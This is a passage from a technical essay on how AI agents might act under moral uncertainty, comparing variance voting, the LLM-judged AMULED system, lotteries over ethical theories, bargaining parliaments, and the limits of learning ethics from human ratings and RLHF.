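The training would also have to change. Ecoffet and Lehman's networks learn in episodes with fixed credences, so the agent's actions cannot change them. If a designer updated the credences only from outside, the agent would have no incentive to ask the companion in Cake or Death which theory is right. To learn the value of asking, it would have to train in simulations where its credences change after each observation. The credences would then be part of the state, like the belief in a POMDP.

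Changing variances further complicate variance voting. Hänni and Popper's theorem requires a single set of starting weights, which change afterwards only in proportion to how well each theory predicted the intuitions. Variance voting gives each theory the weight $C_i/\sigma_i$. If learning changes the agent's policy, it can also change the ratio between the theories' variances, which shifts the weights for a reason unrelated to the evidence. The agent can then be Pareto efficient in each decision and still follow a policy that does worse under every theory than some alternative. A designer could prevent this by fixing the variances at their values under the prior, but they would then no longer match what the agent encounters.

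### AMULED: a language model as judge

Writing a score table is feasible for a trolley problem but not for ordinary life. Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, use a language model to judge actions instead. Their system, AMULED, first trains an agent on a practical task with ordinary rewards and no ethics. It then retrains the agent on moral feedback, in these steps:

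1. A program describes the current state in words and sends it to a language model, GPT-4o-mini in the main tests.
2. The model answers as five different judges, each fully committed to one framework: consequentialist, deontological, virtue, care or social justice ethics. Each answer gives every available action a probability, called a belief.
3. The system measures how far each framework's beliefs are from the others' and gives less weight to frameworks that disagree with the rest.
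4. It averages the beliefs with these weights, then combines the average with itself by Dempster's rule, a method for merging evidence from several sensors.
5. The result for each action becomes a reward. A penalty for departing from the original policy keeps the agent from forgetting its task.

The distance in the third step is the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

$$D(m_i,m_j) = H\!\left(\frac{m_i+m_j}{2}\right) - \frac{H(m_i)+H(m_j)}{2},$$

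where $m_i$ is the list of beliefs from framework $i$ and $H$ is entropy, which is higher the more evenly the beliefs are spread. Write $\bar D_i$ for a framework's average distance from the others. When all the beliefs are about single actions, as they are here, the weights simplify to

$$w_i \propto \frac{e^{H(m_i)}}{\bar D_i},$$

and Dempster's rule amounts to raising each averaged belief to the fifth power and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

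Suppose there are two actions and four frameworks give the first a belief of 0.8, while the fifth gives it 0.2. The fifth framework's average distance from the others is four times that of each of the other four, so its weight is 1/17 instead of 1/5. The weighted average for the first action is 0.765, compared with 0.68 for a plain average. Raising the averages to the fifth power and normalizing them gives that action a reward of 0.997, which turns a clear but far from unanimous majority into near certainty.

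Oddly, the entropy term also means that if two frameworks are equally far from the rest, one that splits its probability evenly between two actions gets twice the weight of one that puts it all on a single action.

### How this differs from Bayesian updating

AMULED's last step multiplies and rescales, as Bayes' theorem does, and gives the same result as a Bayesian calculation with five independent pieces of evidence that happen to be identical. But AMULED's five pieces of evidence aren't independent, because they are copies of one average of beliefs that all came from the same language model.

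The weights also measure agreement rather than accuracy. If four frameworks predicted that a bystander would approve, a fifth predicted disapproval, and the bystander disapproved, Bayes' theorem would raise the credence in the fifth. AMULED would reduce the fifth framework's influence because it disagreed with the others, and it has no step that takes the bystander's reaction into account. It also recalculates the weights in every state, so no credence in a framework carries over from one decision to the next. The agent learns which actions the combined frameworks favour, but the frameworks are not updated in response to what happens.

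### Milk and grandmothers

Dubey and colleagues tested AMULED on two simulated tasks. In the first, a robot fetches milk by crossing an eight-by-eight grid that contains 11 babies. Five are crying, and the robot soothes them by passing through their squares. The other six are asleep, and the robot wakes them if it passes through theirs. There are 3,432 shortest routes to the milk, so the robot can usually behave well without a detour.

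AMULED did better on this task than an agent trained on simulated human feedback from a program that followed fixed ethical rules. A simple hand-written reward, which gave 1 point for each crying baby and −1 for each sleeping one, did better still. GPT-4o-mini sometimes recognised that a baby was asleep to the right and stated that waking it would be wrong, but went right anyway because the milk lay in that direction. Going up would have been just as quick. The model reasoned adequately about the ethics in these cases but misunderstood the grid.

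In the second task, the agent drives on a five-lane road for 300 steps. It should avoid other cars, keep to its lane where possible and rescue grandmothers stranded in traffic by driving up to them. A handwritten reward of 400 per grandmother and 20 for each step without a lane change made the agent rescue many grandmothers but also crash and change lanes excessively. The agent with simulated human feedback rescued about 10 and had around 4 collisions. AMULED rescued more than that but fewer than the agent with the handwritten reward, and it balanced rescues and driving better. It still collided more often than the agent trained only on driving.

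Dubey and colleagues also trained an agent with each framework alone and compared the results over 50 episodes. The consequentialist judge favoured inaction on the road and led to the fewest rescues. This is strange, since consequentialists judge actions by how much good they do, and it suggests that the beliefs partly reflect how the language model reads a prompt. When the researchers told the model to be moral without naming a framework, the agent woke more babies and soothed fewer.

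AMULED's method of combining beliefs met most of the ethical goals better than a majority vote, the highest single belief or a plain average, but it was not the best on lane changes. No people judged the resulting behaviour. Dubey and colleagues recommend the system for routine, low-stakes uses such as kitchen robots, as a supplement to human oversight.

### Later systems

Other recent work trains the language model itself. *MoralReason* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach models to apply a given ethical framework (utilitarian, deontological or virtue ethics) to unfamiliar cases. Its dataset has 680 ambiguous scenarios, each with reasoning from all three frameworks. A model that applied frameworks faithfully would make a better judge for a system like AMULED, though someone would still have to decide how to weight the frameworks. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) warns in its subtitle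 that training models on moral arguments, with rewards they assign themselves, makes them "decisive but pliable". *MoralityGym* (2026) is a benchmark of hierarchical moral alignment for agents that act over many steps, and it may help with the shortage of richer test environments that Ecoffet and Lehman noted.

Szabo and Modgil do change the credences, with a calculation that looks Bayesian. Their firefighting robot must choose between a room full of scarce insulin and a room with an unconscious patient. Its initial credences are 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. Because its forecast of how many people will need the insulin is unreliable, it multiplies the utilitarian credence by 0.1 and leaves the other unchanged. Rescaled to sum to 1, the credences become 0.13 and 0.87. But the 0.1 is a rating of how reliable the theory's verdict is in this situation, not the probability of anything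 the robot has observed.

The ratings also apply to one action at a time. The patient's fate is easy to predict, so the robot keeps its original credences for that room. Using different credences for different actions can make an agent reject an option that every theory prefers. In Szabo and Modgil's example, act utilitarianism scores the insulin room at 1 and the patient's room at 0, while a second, partly rule-based utilitarianism scores them at 4 and 3. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4 for the insulin room and 0.13 and 0.87 for the patient's, the weighted totals are 2.2 and 2.61, so the robot goes to the patient. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined, and argue that it isn't necessarily a fault.

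A Bayesian agent that follows MEC can't make this choice, because when it decides, its credence in each theory is the same for every action it considers. It would treat doubts about the forecast as uncertainty about how many people need the insulin, without changing its credence in utilitarianism.

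## Deciding between ethical theories by lot

A much simpler rule than variance voting also works without a common scale. The agent picks one theory at random, with probability equal to its credence in that theory, and does what the theory recommends. Posterior sampling uses the same draw because acting on unlikely hypotheses produces evidence about them. But some people recommend this lottery for settling moral questions even when the agent will learn nothing from it.

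Writers on moral uncertainty call this the sortition model, after the practice of filling public offices by lot. The agent gives each theory a length equal to its credence, lays the theories end to end on a line from 0 to 100, and picks a random point to select one. It can draw again when its credences change, or at fixed intervals such as daily. Voting theorists call the procedure random dictator, because one randomly chosen voter decides for everybody. As Ecoffet and Lehman note, this doesn't break Arrow's rule against dictators, since nobody picks the dictator in advance. Random dictator is also the only voting rule involving chance that meets a related set of conditions Allan Gibbard published in 1977.

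### What the lottery gets right

The lottery needs no common scale, and it also works for theories that only permit or forbid options without scoring them. MEC struggles with such theories, and some theories cause it more serious problems. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) mentions theories on which most options can't be compared at all. On one understanding, even a tiny credence in such a theory leaves MEC without an answer, whereas a lottery has trouble only when the agent draws that theory.

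The draw also limits an extreme theory to a share of the decisions proportional to its credence. A theory with a credence of 0.49 decides nearly half of them, whereas under My Favourite Theory it might decide none.

Supporters of the lottery also call it fair, but how much fairness matters depends on what a credence represents. If a credence is the share of a population that holds a view, the lottery lets each group's view decide some of the time, and the people in those groups may be entitled to that. If a credence is the probability that a theory is right, fairness doesn't require giving a false theory any chance, and the agent could expect to follow the true theory more often by always choosing the most probable one.

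### Worse for one theory and better for none

Suppose the agent on its way to the noon appointment can also phone for help without stopping. Theory U scores this at 3, because all three people benefit. Theory D scores it at 0, the same as walking on in silence, because both keep the promise. Silence doesn't score higher than phoning under any theory, and it scores much lower under U. But the agent draws D with probability 0.568, and if it then breaks the tie by tossing a coin, it walks past without phoning 28 per cent of the time overall.

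The agent can easily repair this fault by keeping the options that the first theory ranks joint best, then drawing another theory to choose among them, and so on until one option is left. An option that some theory ranks below an alternative, and no theory ranks above it, can then never be chosen. But this repair still ignores the stakes. If the first theory rates one option even slightly above the rest, the agent chooses it, however much worse it is according to the other theories.

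Ecoffet and Lehman's objection is harder to answer. In their example, option A scores 0 under one theory and 100 under another, option C scores 100 and 0, and option B scores 99 under both. The lottery never chooses B because neither theory ranks it first. With even credences, the lottery's average score is 50 under each theory, while B's is 99. This comparison needs no common scale because it compares scores only within each theory. B remains better under both theories as long as both credences are below 0.99.

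A lottery can also be the better choice. If B scored 40 under both theories, an even draw between A and C would have a higher expected score under each. The problem is that the agent draws without checking whether some option beats the draw. Sewell and colleagues, whose work Ecoffet and Lehman cite, relaxed Gibbard's conditions and found a partly random voting rule that does choose compromises. Ecoffet and Lehman still reject it because they object to every rule that leaves a moral decision to chance.

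### The doomsday button

One option in their second example is a doomsday button, which might shut down the internet forever. Some theory, perhaps one opposed to all technology, favors this option, whereas no theory favors the doomsday option in their trolley experiments.

| | Credence | Option A | Option B | Option C | Button |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | 39.9% | 0 | 50 | 100 | −1,000 |
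| Theory 2 | 60% | 100 | 50 | 25 | −10,000 |
| Theory 3 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

Another version of the paper omits option C and gives all of Theory 3's scores as 0, although the theory still favours the button in the caption. The zeros must be a mistake, and they would spoil the example because an indifferent theory could lead to a press only through a tie, and a second draw to break the tie would prevent that.

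If the agent draws a theory at every step, it presses the button with probability 0.001 each time. The chance of at least one press is

$$1 - 0.999^{n}$$

after $n$ steps, which is 9.5 per cent after 100 steps, 63 per cent after 1,000 and above 99.99 per cent after 10,000. One press is enough.

MEC scores option A at 60 and the button at about −6,399, so an agent following MEC never presses the button. But if Theory 3 scored the button above about 6.5 million, the agent would press it at the first opportunity. Under the lottery, the risk of pressing it is 0.1 per cent per draw, whatever the score. The lottery therefore protects the agent against an improbable theory with enormous numbers, but it adds a small risk from every improbable theory, including those that MEC would safely ignore.

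These figures keep the credences fixed, as Ecoffet and Lehman do. A Bayesian agent's credence in Theory 3 should fall if the theory is false. If the evidence halves it at every step, the total chance of a press is at most

$$0.001 + 0.0005 + 0.00025 + \dots = 0.002,$$

so it stays near 0.2 per cent however long the agent runs. Half of that risk comes from the first draw, before the agent has learned anything.

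The reply works only while evidence keeps arriving. If it stopped after ten steps, the credence would stay at about one in a million, and the chance of a press would reach one half after roughly 710,000 further steps. The evidence must also come from something other than the button. If Theories 1 and 3 predict the same reactions to everything except a press, no reaction before the press can be evidence for one over the other, and the risk keeps accumulating. The risk also keeps accumulating if no credence is allowed to fall below a fixed positive minimum.

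The agent also cannot assume that the evidence will go against Theory 3. It gives the theory a one in a thousand chance of being right, and if the theory is right, good evidence would raise the agent's credence in it until the agent pressed. Including this case, the agent estimates the total risk at about 0.3 per cent.

### Drawing once

Ecoffet and Lehman consider drawing a complete policy at random only once, before deployment. The total risk is then 0.1 per cent. They doubt this would work in practice, because many teams would deploy many agents, each with its own draw. A thousand independent agents bring the risk back to 63 per cent. Every revision of the credences would also seem to require a new draw.

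The agent can partly solve the second difficulty by keeping its random point on the line and moving only the boundaries between theories when its credences change. If Theory 3 lies at one end and its credence never rises above its starting value, the agent will press only if its point falls within the first 0.1 per cent of the line, however many times it revises its credences. Different teams could even share one point. But an agent that keeps its point no longer tries one theory after another, so it loses the exploration that makes posterior sampling useful.

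Frequent draws also give an agent that plans ahead a reason to bind its future choices. On a day when it follows D, it has a reason to prevent itself from following U tomorrow, for example by signing a contract that binds it to keep every promise. If every theory would lead the agent to do this, the first draw decides which theory it follows permanently. If only one extreme theory would, and the agent draws daily, a credence of 0.01 in that theory gives a 97 per cent chance that the agent will be locked into it within a year. A designer can remove this motive by scoring only what happens before the next draw, but under most ethical theories what happens afterwards matters too.

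### Splitting a theory in two

The number of theories depends partly on how finely someone distinguishes them, and this can change what some decision rules recommend. Newberry and Ord imagine a person with a credence of 0.9 in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten variants, and 0.1 in egoism. My Favourite Theory selects egoism, because each utilitarian variant has a credence of only 0.09.

Ecoffet and Lehman found the same weakness in a version of their voting scheme that scales each theory's budget by its credence. Suppose that a vote of size $v$ costs $v^2$, and that an agent facing the trolley problem has a credence of 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in deontology. Each theory spends its whole budget on its favourite action. Utilitarianism casts $\sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.77$ for diverting the trolley and deontology casts $\sqrt{0.4} \approx 0.63$ for doing nothing, so the agent diverts it.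 If the designer then splits deontology into two forms with a credence of 0.2 each, both still favour doing nothing, but together they cast $2\sqrt{0.2} \approx 0.89$, so the agent does nothing.

Splitting the theory does not affect a lottery by credence, because the probabilities add. Doing nothing still has a chance of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If the two forms disagreed about the case, the chances would change, as they should. But this is no reason to prefer a lottery to MEC or to the scheme that Ecoffet and Lehman adopted. Splitting does not affect those either, because MEC also adds credences and the scheme scales votes rather than budgets.

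### Runoffs and random mixtures

Runoff randomisation spreads the decision over three draws. Under each theory, the agent sorts the options into those the theory forbids, those it tolerates and those it approves. It then draws a theory for each round:

1. It removes whatever the first theory forbids.
2. It keeps only what the second theory approves.
3. It takes whichever remaining option the third theory ranks highest.

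If a theory would remove every remaining option, the agent draws another.

In the example with the compromise, suppose each theory forbids the option it scores at 0 and approves the other two. With equal credences, the agent chooses B unless it draws the same theory three times. It therefore chooses B in three out of four decisions, and each theory's average score is 86.75 instead of 50. The button remains an option only if the agent draws Theory 3 in both of the first two rounds, which happens once in a million decisions.

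The rule has to distinguish a low score from a prohibition, but theories that only score options don't make that distinction. If every theory could remove options before the first draw, one very improbable theory could forbid everything except the option it ranks highest.

Convex randomisation draws a mixture of theories instead of a single one. Each theory becomes a point whose coordinates are its scores for the options. The agent picks a random point strictly inside the smallest convex shape containing all these points, and takes the option with the highest coordinate there. Every theory has some weight in the mixture, so the agent never takes an option that is worse than another under one theory and better under none. Adding a near-copy of a theory hardly changes the shape. The shape has an interior only if there are more theories than options. With two theories, though, the agent can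 draw from the line between their points, and it would then choose the compromise 98 per cent of the time.

However, the scores have to be on a common scale, which removes the lottery's main attraction. The method also ignores credences. With the scores in the doomsday table, a random point in the triangle between the three theories leads to a press about 0.08 per cent of the time, whether the credence in Theory 3 is one in a thousand or one in a billion. Even if an agent updates correctly on every approval it observes, the updates don't affect what it does.

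### Bargaining before the draw

Newberry and Ord propose an imaginary parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the agent's credence in it. The delegates first negotiate, and can trade votes on one issue for votes on another or propose new options. Then they vote, and each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes, which Newberry and Ord call proportional chances voting. It differs from random dictator in that a delegate may have promised to vote for a compromise.

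The prospect of a lottery gives even a large majority an incentive to bargain. Under ordinary voting, delegates with 60 per cent of the seats could ignore the rest. Under a lottery, they face a 40 per cent chance of getting the other side's favourite, so they have a reason to agree on an option that scores 99 for everyone.

In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. She has a credence of 0.4 in a theory that counts only human welfare and recommends pork pie, and 0.3 in one that counts the welfare of all vertebrates and recommends linguine with clams. She gives 0.1 to a theory that counts all animals and recommends lentil curry, and 0.2 to a ban on pork, which permits either the linguine or the curry. If she chose a theory by a plain lottery weighted by her credences, she would eat pork 40 per cent of the time. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would most plausibly settle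 on the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it. They don't derive this, because the example doesn't specify how strongly each theory favours one dish over another.

They then remove the lottery. The delegates negotiate as if chance will decide, but the agent takes the option with the most votes. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, had described the same trick, which works because the delegates are imaginary and never learn that there is no lottery. His example is a person with a credence of 0.9 in egoism and 0.1 in utilitarianism, who might live selfishly but give part of their income to research on existential risks, where the utilitarian delegates think the money matters most.

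The table compares the rules on Ecoffet and Lehman's two examples, assuming that delegates maximise their theory's expected score and that credences are equal in the first example.

| Rule | Chance of choosing the compromise | Average score under each theory | Chance of pressing the button, per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain lottery | 0 | 50 | 0.1% |
| Runoff randomisation | 75% | 86.75 | 0.0001% |
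| Convex randomisation | 98% | 98.02 | 0.08% |
| Proportional chances voting | 100% | 99 | 0.1% |
| The same bargaining, with the most votes deciding | 100% | 99 | 0 |

Proportional chances voting does not reduce the risk of a press here. Theory 3 scores all the other options at 0, so the other delegates have nothing to offer its delegates in exchange for their votes. If the parliament considered several decisions together, the other delegates might win those votes with concessions on other decisions.

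Taking the option with the most votes removes that risk but brings back majority rule whenever bargaining fails. In a single case of the promise example, U and D have nothing to trade, so the agent would keep its promise every time, as under My Favourite Theory. U's credence of 0.432 would not affect the choice.

Newberry and Ord consider inconsistency the main theoretical defect. Suppose that three theories have equal credence, and that the first ranks three options A, B, C from best to worst, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so every option loses one pairwise vote. A parliament that takes one small decision at a time can also produce a series of choices that every theory thinks worse than some other series. Putting all of life's decisions into a single vote would prevent this, but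 nobody could work out the result.

### Shares instead of chances

In some decisions, an agent can give every theory its share without a lottery. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, discuss Jane, who is giving away her fortune. She has a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which a dollar spent on deworming children is five times as choiceworthy as a dollar spent on local soup kitchens, and 0.4 in a theory on which the reverse is true. On a common scale, a dollar for deworming has an expected score of 3.4 and a dollar for soup kitchens 2.6, so under MEC she should give everything to deworming. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should divide the money 60 to 40, as some large donors already seem to do.

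Kaczmarek and colleagues model each theory as the owner of a share of the agent's resources. The owners may sign a contract only if each expects to gain. Suppose Jane is evenly divided between a theory on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating people is gravely wrong. If half of her money went to a fertility programme and half to contraception, the effects would cancel and the result would score 0 under both theories. Giving all the money to bed nets against malaria would score 3 under each, so the owners agree to do that. The model uses Nash bargaining to choose among possible contracts, which maximises the product of the owners' gains compared with having no agreement.

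When an agent can't divide its choice, each owner instead gets a lottery ticket whose chance of winning equals the agent's credence in that owner's theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a flooded mine with ten giraffes in one shaft and twenty canaries in the other. Blocking either shaft saves all the animals in it and drowns the rest, while partly blocking both kills them all. The agent has equal credence in the views of the philosophers Peter Singer and Shelly Kagan. On Singer's view a canary counts as much as a giraffe, and on Kagan's it counts a quarter as much, a figure chosen for this example.

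| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Block the giraffes' shaft | 10 | 10 |
| Block the canaries' shaft | 20 | 5 |
| Toss a coin between the two | 15 | 7.5 |
| Block neither, as printed | 16 | 8 |
| Block neither, counting the survivors | 18 | 9 |

If the agent blocks neither shaft, six giraffes and twelve canaries survive. That makes 18 and 9, so the 16 and 8 that Kaczmarek and colleagues print appear to be a mistake. With either pair of figures, both owners prefer blocking neither shaft to the coin toss, and they sign a contract to block neither.

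The mistake matters more for the comparison with MEC. With the printed scores, MEC would save the canaries if a giraffe's life had the same value on both views (12.5 against 12 for blocking neither). It would save the giraffes if a canary's life had the same value on both views (25 against 24). With the corrected scores, MEC blocks neither in both cases, which agrees with the bargain.

Bargaining can't help when the theories recommend opposite things. In one of Kaczmarek and colleagues' cases, an agent could save two strangers from a trolley by pushing a man, George, in front of it, and has a credence of 0.1 in a theory that recommends this. No contract is possible, so the lottery gives George a 10 per cent chance of dying. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. They therefore offer a second version, in which the agent takes whichever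 option the lottery makes most likely, and leave open which version is better. The second version spares George but, like the parliament without its lottery, it always follows the more likely theory in such cases.

How much the owners can agree on also depends on when they bargain. Hänni and Popper's diner, with credences of 0.2 in theory A and 0.8 in theory H, will consult her intuition about animals before choosing a meal. If the owners bargain only after she has consulted it, they have nothing to trade, because A favors abstaining from meat and H favors eating it. Tickets based on her new credences then amount to posterior sampling.

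If the owners bargain beforehand, the tickets alone are worth −72 to A and 8 to H. A policy of eating meat only if animals seem not to matter is worth −9 to A and 9 to H, because each owner expects the intuition to support its own theory. This policy is also the Nash bargain, so the owners would agree to let the evidence decide, and they could do so without a common scale.

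## What rewards can and cannot show about ethics

An agreement to let the evidence decide helps only if the theories predict different evidence. Suppose the promise-breaking agent considers a third theory, V, which counts people as U does but counts animals as well. The designer gives U a prior credence of 0.45, V 0.15 and D 0.4. Every case so far has involved only people, so U and V have given each reaction the same probability, and

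$$\frac{P(U\mid \text{data})}{P(V\mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{data}\mid U)}{P(\text{data}\mid V)}\times\frac{P(U)}{P(V)} = 1\times 3.$$

Enough approvals would reduce the credence in D almost to zero and leave U at 0.75 and V at 0.25. Further approvals would not change this three-to-one ratio. When the agent first has to choose between keeping an appointment and helping an injured dog, its credences in U and V will still be in the ratio the designer set, however much it has learned about promises.

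If raters also judged cases with animals, U and V would become identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would be enough to tell which is true. But some theories recommend the same choices in every case, so no new case can distinguish them by their recommendations.

### Theories that recommend the same acts

An agent that learns by watching people's choices often meets this problem. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell worked out, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, which changes to a reward function preserve the best policy whatever the MDP. A designer can multiply every reward by the same positive number, or add

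$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

to the reward for each move from state $s$ to state $s'$. Here $\Phi$, the potential, gives every state a number, with zero for final states. The agent gains the potential of each state it enters and gives it back on leaving, so the additions cancel over a whole episode, apart from an amount fixed by the starting state. Any other change can make a different policy best in some MDP.

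Suppose U gives 2 points for helping someone and none for setting out to help, while theory I also values intentions. With $\gamma = 0.9$, theory I below is U plus a potential of 1 for being on the way to help.

| | U | I |
|---|---|---|
| Setting out | 0 | 0.9 |
| Finishing | 2 | 1 |
| Turning back | 0 | −1 |
| Discounted total for setting out and finishing | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Discounted total for setting out and turning back | 0 | 0 |

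The theories disagree about whether setting out is already praiseworthy, but their followers would always act alike. A rater who scored every step could tell the theories apart in one episode.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) derived what unlimited data of several kinds cannot determine about a reward function, beyond the rewards for impossible transitions.

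| Unlimited data | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| Choices by someone who errs at random, but less often when more is at stake | Potentials, and the division of an act's score among its possible results |
| The exact total score of every complete episode | Potentials that are zero at the start |
| Comparisons, with random errors, between any two stretches of behaviour | Nothing further |

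An agent can learn more from comparisons with random errors than from perfect ones. In a widely used model, a rater chooses option A over option B with probability $1/(1+e^{-g})$, where $g$ is A's score minus B's. The rater chooses A 73 per cent of the time if it is 1 point better and 88 per cent of the time if it is 2 points better. A rater who never erred would choose A every time in both cases, so the agent would learn only the ranking. But the agent can recover the size of the difference only if it knows the exact form of the errors.

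This model is standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the common method of training language models on people's ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out that comparing pairs of responses identifies only differences between rewards. Adding 100 to every response's score would not change any comparison. The zero point that a worst-case planner needs must therefore come from another source.

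People who are still learning what to do reveal less about their preferences. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a learner whose average regret shrinks to zero. In general, such a learner's behaviour shows only which action they prefer most in each state, not how they rank the others.

Failing to distinguish two ethical theories from the data may be harmless until circumstances change. Suppose that attempts to help succeed half the time. One theory gives 2 points for success and 0 for failure, and another gives 1 point for trying, whatever the result. Both value an attempt at 1, so if walking on scores 0.5, both recommend helping. In a new town where attempts succeed one time in ten, the first theory values an attempt at 0.2 and recommends walking on, while the second still recommends helping. Choices from the old town can't show which theory the people there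 held, but a bystander's reaction to the result can, because only the first theory predicts different reactions to success and failure.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if the data reveal only each act's expected long-run score, the learned function can take almost any value wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones. The result depends on letting rewards vary with an act's outcome, as they would under a theory that judges acts by their consequences. Data from several environments can narrow the possibilities. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) proposes a robust method for cases where many functions still fit the data.

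### Raters who disagree

If raters hold different views, their answers may not even determine the average view. Suppose one fifth of raters think a painful truth is 10 points better than a kind lie, and the rest think the lie is 0.51 points better. In the model above, the truth wins half of all comparisons, just as it would if every rater were indifferent, yet on average these raters score the truth 1.6 points higher. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) states that no RLHF algorithm can recover the average reward for every population, even from infinite data.

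The agent could find the two groups in this example by asking each rater several times, since members of the first group would almost always choose the truth. Whether preferences conflict within individual raters or between them affects what a model learns. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models trained on the preferences of one rater who liked both short and long texts behaved very differently from models trained on those of two raters who each liked one kind. In ethics, a population of people who are each torn between U and D likewise differs from one divided into convinced followers of each.

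Asking for a different kind of choice can sometimes reveal more about preferences. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) shows that choices of the best of three options can reveal how preferences are correlated, while choices between two can't.

### When every theory is wrong

Theories that make different predictions may all be wrong. When bystanders approve of 60 per cent of broken promises, the agent comes to favour U, which predicts 80 per cent, over D, which predicts 30, and it does so quickly. In a typical run of 100 ratings, with 60 approvals, the odds on U rise by a factor of

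$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.3}\right)^{60}\left(\frac{0.2}{0.7}\right)^{40} \approx 6{,}200.$$

Starting from even odds, the agent is then 99.98 per cent sure of U.

The posterior favours the theory with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, a measure of how badly a theory predicts the data on average. If the true approval rate is $p$ and a theory predicts $q$, the divergence is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

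Here it is 0.105 for U and 0.192 for D. The difference, 0.087, is the average gain in the log odds on U per rating. Jewson (2026) notes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the prior's influence fades as data accumulate, but the effect of misspecification generally does not.

Individual runs can differ widely from the typical result. With 65 approvals out of 100, the odds would be about 440 million to one in favour of U, and with 55 they would be 11 to one against it. About a quarter of all runs of 100 ratings favour D. If the true approval rate were exactly at the tipping point of about 56 per cent, the credences would never settle. After 100 ratings, the odds would exceed 1,000 to one in one direction or the other in about half of all runs, and later ratings would eventually reverse them. Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model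 is Incorrect* that when the model is wrong, the posterior may stay within a set of several hypotheses without ever converging on one.

Of the theories the agent considers, the one that best predicts approvals may still be wrong about ethics. Suppose that D is right and the agent ought to keep its promises, but bystanders often approve when it breaks one to help someone, because they enjoy seeing people helped. The agent then rejects the right theory only because that theory was paired with a false assumption about bystanders.

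A designer could add a version of D in which bystanders approve 60 per cent of the time. Given equal priors, the typical 100 ratings would favour this version over the original U by 35,000 to one. But the designer should also add such a version of U, since bystanders might approve 60 per cent of the time even if U is right. Suppose the new versions each receive a tenth of the credence in their theory. Both then predict the data perfectly, the credence in both original versions becomes negligible, and the credence in U returns to 0.5. The agent may therefore become certain of the wrong theory if it makes one narrow assumption about raters, but it learns nothing about ethics from the approval rate if its assumptions are broad enough to fit any rate.

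The designer needs independent evidence about the raters. For example, bystanders could judge cases where U and D agree on what is right. Their answers would show how often they make mistakes, at least in such cases.

With a large set of hypotheses, the posterior may not settle on the least bad one. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) tossed a fair coin for each data point. On heads, they scattered the point at random around a flat line, and on tails they placed it exactly on the line. They then used a Bayesian model that allowed curves of increasing complexity but required the scatter to be the same everywhere. The flat line was the best available hypothesis and had substantial prior credence, but the posterior moved to more and more complicated curves as data accumulated.

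The learner behaved well when the scatter was constant, so the easy points caused the problem. A collection of moral judgements also mixes easy cases, on which everyone agrees, with hard ones. A learner that assumes the same error rate for both might similarly prefer theories with too many exceptions. Grünwald and van Ommen caution that their example shows what can happen in principle, and that further study is needed to find out whether it happens with real data.

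RLHF usually gives each response a single score, which can misrepresent raters' preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four responses, a, b, c and d. Raters prefer b to d 98 per cent of the time, d to c 94 per cent and c to b 64 per cent. These preferences form a cycle, which no set of scores can fit. One weighted measure of the preferences favours a and b over c and d, but the best-fitting scores give a and b the lower average.

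Optimising a partly wrong reward can make outcomes worse. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the learned reward mixes true acceptability with an irrelevant feature that raters happened to reward. Optimising it moves a model towards outputs with more of that feature. In one example, the share of acceptable outputs falls even though the reward predicted acceptability during training. Similarly, an ethical theory that predicts past approvals well could become a poor guide once an agent tries hard to maximise it.

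### Ratings that repeat each other

So far each rating has counted as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose ten bystanders approve of a broken promise, but nine of them simply copy the first. Their ratings amount to one approval, which raises the agent's credence in U from 0.5 to 0.727. If the agent treats all ten as independent, it multiplies the odds on U by 8/3 ten times, to about 18,000 to one, and its credence rises to 0.99995.

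Raising the likelihood to a power $w$ between 0 and 1 reduces this overconfidence:

$$P_w(u\mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{data}\mid u)^w\,P(u).$$

With $w = 1$ this is Bayes' theorem, and with $w = 0$ the credences never change. For ten copies of one rating, $w = 0.1$ gives the correct odds of 8/3. Partial dependence requires a value in between. A standard approximation from survey statistics treats $n$ ratings with correlation $\rho$ as

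$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten ratings with a correlation of 0.5 therefore count as about 1.8, so $w$ is 0.18 and the odds on U are about 6 to 1.

If the agent knows which ratings are copies, it should count each opinion once instead. Suppose that ten approving ratings all copy one opinion, while ten independent ratings disapprove. Counting each opinion once gives the correct odds, about 100,000 to one against U. The 20 ratings contain 11 independent opinions, which suggests the power $w = 11/20$, but this gives odds of only 4.5 to one because it reduces the weight of every rating equally, including those that deserve full weight.

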